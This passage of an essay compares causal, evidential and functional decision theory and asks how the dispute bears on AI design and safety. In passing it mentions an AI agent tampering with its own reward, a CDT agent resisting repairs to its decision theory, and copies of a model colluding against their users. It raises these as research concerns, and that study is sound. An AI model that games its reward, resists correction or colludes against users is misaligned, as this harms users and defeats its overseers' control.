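Some of these disputes disappear once people specify which game they mean. Binmore considers players who can visibly commit themselves to cooperate only with those who have made the same commitment. He accepts that this commitment is rational if players can make it, but says that choosing between commitments is a different game from the prisoner's dilemma. Tennenholtz's programs, which cooperate only with exact copies of themselves, play a game of this kind, so his result doesn't conflict with Binmore's view. Binmore doubts that people can bind themselves and read one another's commitments so well, but programs can do both more easily.

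Causal theorists and people who design agents are also partly answering different questions. Barnett's distinction between ideal rationality and what to program into an AI suggests that a causal theorist may have good reason not to build CDT into a machine. Similarly, someone who judges acts by their effects on happiness may not want doctors to calculate happiness during an operation. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in *Christiano decision theory excerpt*, says that causal theorists would advise against making an AI that uses CDT, because doing so would have bad consequences. He thinks the two sides differ mainly over which questions are interesting and how to use words such as "right".

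This goes too far, because two developers can answer the same question and still disagree. Suppose two companies separately train similar agents, which will later meet in a prisoner's dilemma without being able to read each other's code. A developer who follows CDT will want her agent to defect, because her choice of program doesn't affect the other company's. A developer who follows EDT may want hers to cooperate. If she thinks there is a 90% chance that the other developer will choose as she does, her expected payoffs are the ones given above, 1.8 for cooperating and 1.2 for defecting.

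There is also a real disagreement about what one copy of an agent should do once it is running, and about whether an agent's way of choosing deserves credit for keeping it out of bad situations. Yudkowsky and Soares present FDT as a normative principle for action, so it competes directly with CDT as philosophers understand it. Some people at MIRI reject the distinction between how a person should choose and how a machine should. They argue that the same standard should apply to both, just as the rules of arithmetic are the same for people and calculators. If someone could copy a causal theorist's brain, the twin prisoner's dilemma would become a practical problem for her as well.

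### Where the fields meet

Philosophers in Cambridge and Munich started a series of workshops with AI researchers in 2017. DECISION-AI's *Decision Theory & the Future of Artificial Intelligence* lists meetings at Trinity College, Cambridge, in July 2017, in Munich in July 2018 and at the Australian National University in Canberra in August 2019. The organisers cancelled a fourth, in Beijing, because of Covid. *Decision Theory & the Future of Artificial Intelligence III*, the Canberra announcement from the Cambridge research centre CSER, names the philosophers Joyce and Hájek and the AI researchers Tom Dietterich and Toby Walsh, among others.

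The series led to a special issue of the philosophy journal *Synthese* in 2021, which Liu and colleagues edited. Two of its seven papers are mainly about Newcomb-like problems: Oesterheld's study of agents that seek an overseer's approval, and Easwaran's classification of problems and theories. The other five have a wider range:

- Marco Zaffalon and Enrique Miranda extend a theory of choice for agents that can't rank every pair of options.
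- Jiji Zhang, Teddy Seidenfeld and Hailin Liu ask what the probabilities in a causal graph mean if the graph describes an agent's beliefs. They allow these probabilities to be indeterminate.
- Jens Kipper argues that intelligence requires data compression. A program that looked up every chess move in a perfect table could play perfectly without being intelligent.
- Reuben Stern shows how an agent can use the order of events to infer what causes what, and applies this to the question of when it can rely on dominance.
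- Tom Everitt and colleagues study when a learning agent has a reason to tamper with its own reward, and how designers can remove that reason.

Researchers also publish in journals outside their own field. Levinstein and Soares argued for FDT in *The Journal of Philosophy*, and the computer scientists Oesterheld and Conitzer published their argument about selling boxes to agents that follow causal decision theory in *The Philosophical Quarterly*. Sometimes people in different fields reach the same idea independently. Soares and Fallenstein credit both Yudkowsky and Spohn with what became the central idea of FDT.

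Yudkowsky and Soares had more trouble publishing their main paper on FDT. Schwarz reviewed it for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected it because it had already been through one round of review. Schwarz published his report as *On Functional Decision Theory*, partly to explain why the theory has had so little success among academic philosophers.

Most specialists in decision theory still side with CDT on Newcomb's problem and would take both boxes. In the 2020 survey by the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers, 73% of 48 such specialists favoured two boxes and 21% favoured one, according to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a commentary on the data. Philosophers as a whole were more evenly split. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* show that, of the 1,071 who answered the question, 39% favoured two boxes and 31% favoured one, while the rest gave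 other answers, such as being undecided. Another 714 skipped the question or didn't know the problem well enough. People outside philosophy may lean towards one box. In 1974, 74% of the 652 *Scientific American* readers who sent in their choices took one box, though they were not a random sample.

The survey gives little support to the idea, held by some, that the dispute comes down to whether people identify with their algorithm or their body. Of the 18 decision theorists in a narrower group of departments who answered a question about personal identity, 67% favoured a psychological view and 17% a biological one. If the idea were right, we would expect more of them to take one box, but 18 people are too few to settle the matter.

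In a 2018 interview, the philosopher Hilary Greaves complained that writers on the newer functional, timeless and updateless decision theories had not matched the precision and rigour of the work on CDT and EDT (Wiblin and Harris, *Philosopher Hilary Greaves on moral cluelessness, population ethics, probability within a multiverse*). She couldn't tell whether they had a real competitor to those two theories or only intriguing ideas that might lead to one.

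The changing names partly support her complaint. Yudkowsky proposed timeless decision theory in 2010, and its supporters gave it up because an agent following it refuses to pay in cases such as counterfactual mugging. *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* describes functional decision theory (FDT) as an umbrella term for approaches similar to the updateless one. Yudkowsky and Soares did write down a formula for FDT, but nobody yet has a general way to construct the graph it needs.

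In response to Greaves's remarks, a MIRI researcher said that MacAskill's and Schwarz's criticisms of FDT were understandable but unpersuasive. The researcher conceded that Schwarz was probably right that the paper on FDT had neglected earlier work in philosophy, and suggested that FDT had a cool reception because academics care less about which theory would have good results if someone built an agent to use it. A colleague placed MIRI's work in the success-first tradition and admitted that MIRI wasn't very good at talking to philosophers. These replies may explain why specialists ignore the newer theories, but they don't make the theories more precise.

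### Does safe AI depend on the answers?

Soares and Fallenstein argue that developers need to understand in theory why a powerful system's decisions will be good in situations nobody has anticipated, because tests can't cover every situation it will meet. In their example, a 2002 experiment, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The algorithm instead turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio, which amplified signals from nearby computers. No simulation of the circuit alone would have revealed this. Soares and Fallenstein also don't expect a system to repair its own decision theory, since a CDT agent would resist some of the repairs.

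The radio shows that tests can miss important things, but the surprise came from its physical surroundings and had nothing to do with the choice between CDT and EDT. People at MIRI have since given a different reason for studying decision theory. They say the odd advice of CDT and EDT suggests that people misunderstand something basic about how decisions work, and that removing this confusion could help researchers understand powerful AI systems in general. They also say their main worry was never that developers would install the wrong decision theory in an AI, and they don't mind if good reasoning arises without explicit programming. Their reason for the research is reasonable, but it is hard to assess because it isn't tied to a safety problem that the work would solve.

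Interactions among AI systems provide a more concrete reason. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game in which a person and an AI each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each gets that many dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing. The person knows that the AI is very good at predicting people, so he writes 9. The AI foresees this and writes 1, because any higher number would leave it with nothing. The person therefore gets $9 and the AI gets only $1, even though the AI is the better predictor.

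Game theorists would recognise 9 and 1 as one of many equilibria of this game, along with 5 and 5. An AI that always wrote 5 would do better only against people who believed that it always did, and it would get nothing against someone who still wrote 9. Binmore doubts that people can commit themselves firmly enough to exploit such games, since even a "last and final offer" is seldom final. But software can commit itself by changing its code and letting others read it. When an AI system bargains with other systems or receives threats, it could therefore matter a great deal which commitments it makes and which commitments by others it gives in to.

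Some researchers doubt that real systems will follow any one theory. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system doesn't have to maximise expected utility to be rational, and that we can predict little about its behaviour by assuming that it does. Developers could build tools whose preferences are coherent only within a particular task. Language models' answers change with prompts and training, which supports these doubts. But copies of a model can exploit one another, or collude against their users, without following a consistent theory.

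Others think that capable AI could settle the matter later. Christiano suggests in Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* that an AI might estimate directly how good each act is, and work out the right decision theory in the process, instead of relying on a formula from its designers. He thinks the case for studying decision theory now is weaker and subtler than people often claim. The best reason he sees is that successful AI systems may be organised around maximising expected utility, and understanding decision theory could then help explain how they pursue goals.

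Soares and Fallenstein answer that people would first have to trust the system enough to let it choose a decision theory, and that present knowledge may not be enough even for that. Waiting also has a drawback if systems start making binding commitments before anyone knows which ones are wise. But a system that people can still correct doesn't need a complete theory from the start, so the argument for waiting is stronger the longer people keep that control.

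MIRI no longer gives this research priority. Its original agenda, Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, listed decision theory as one of four problems in designing reliable agents, together with world-models, logical uncertainty and reasoning about smarter successors. In January 2024, MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research because it had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time unless governments stopped the development of the most advanced systems. Since its reason was a lack of time, the change isn't evidence that decision theory is irrelevant to safety.
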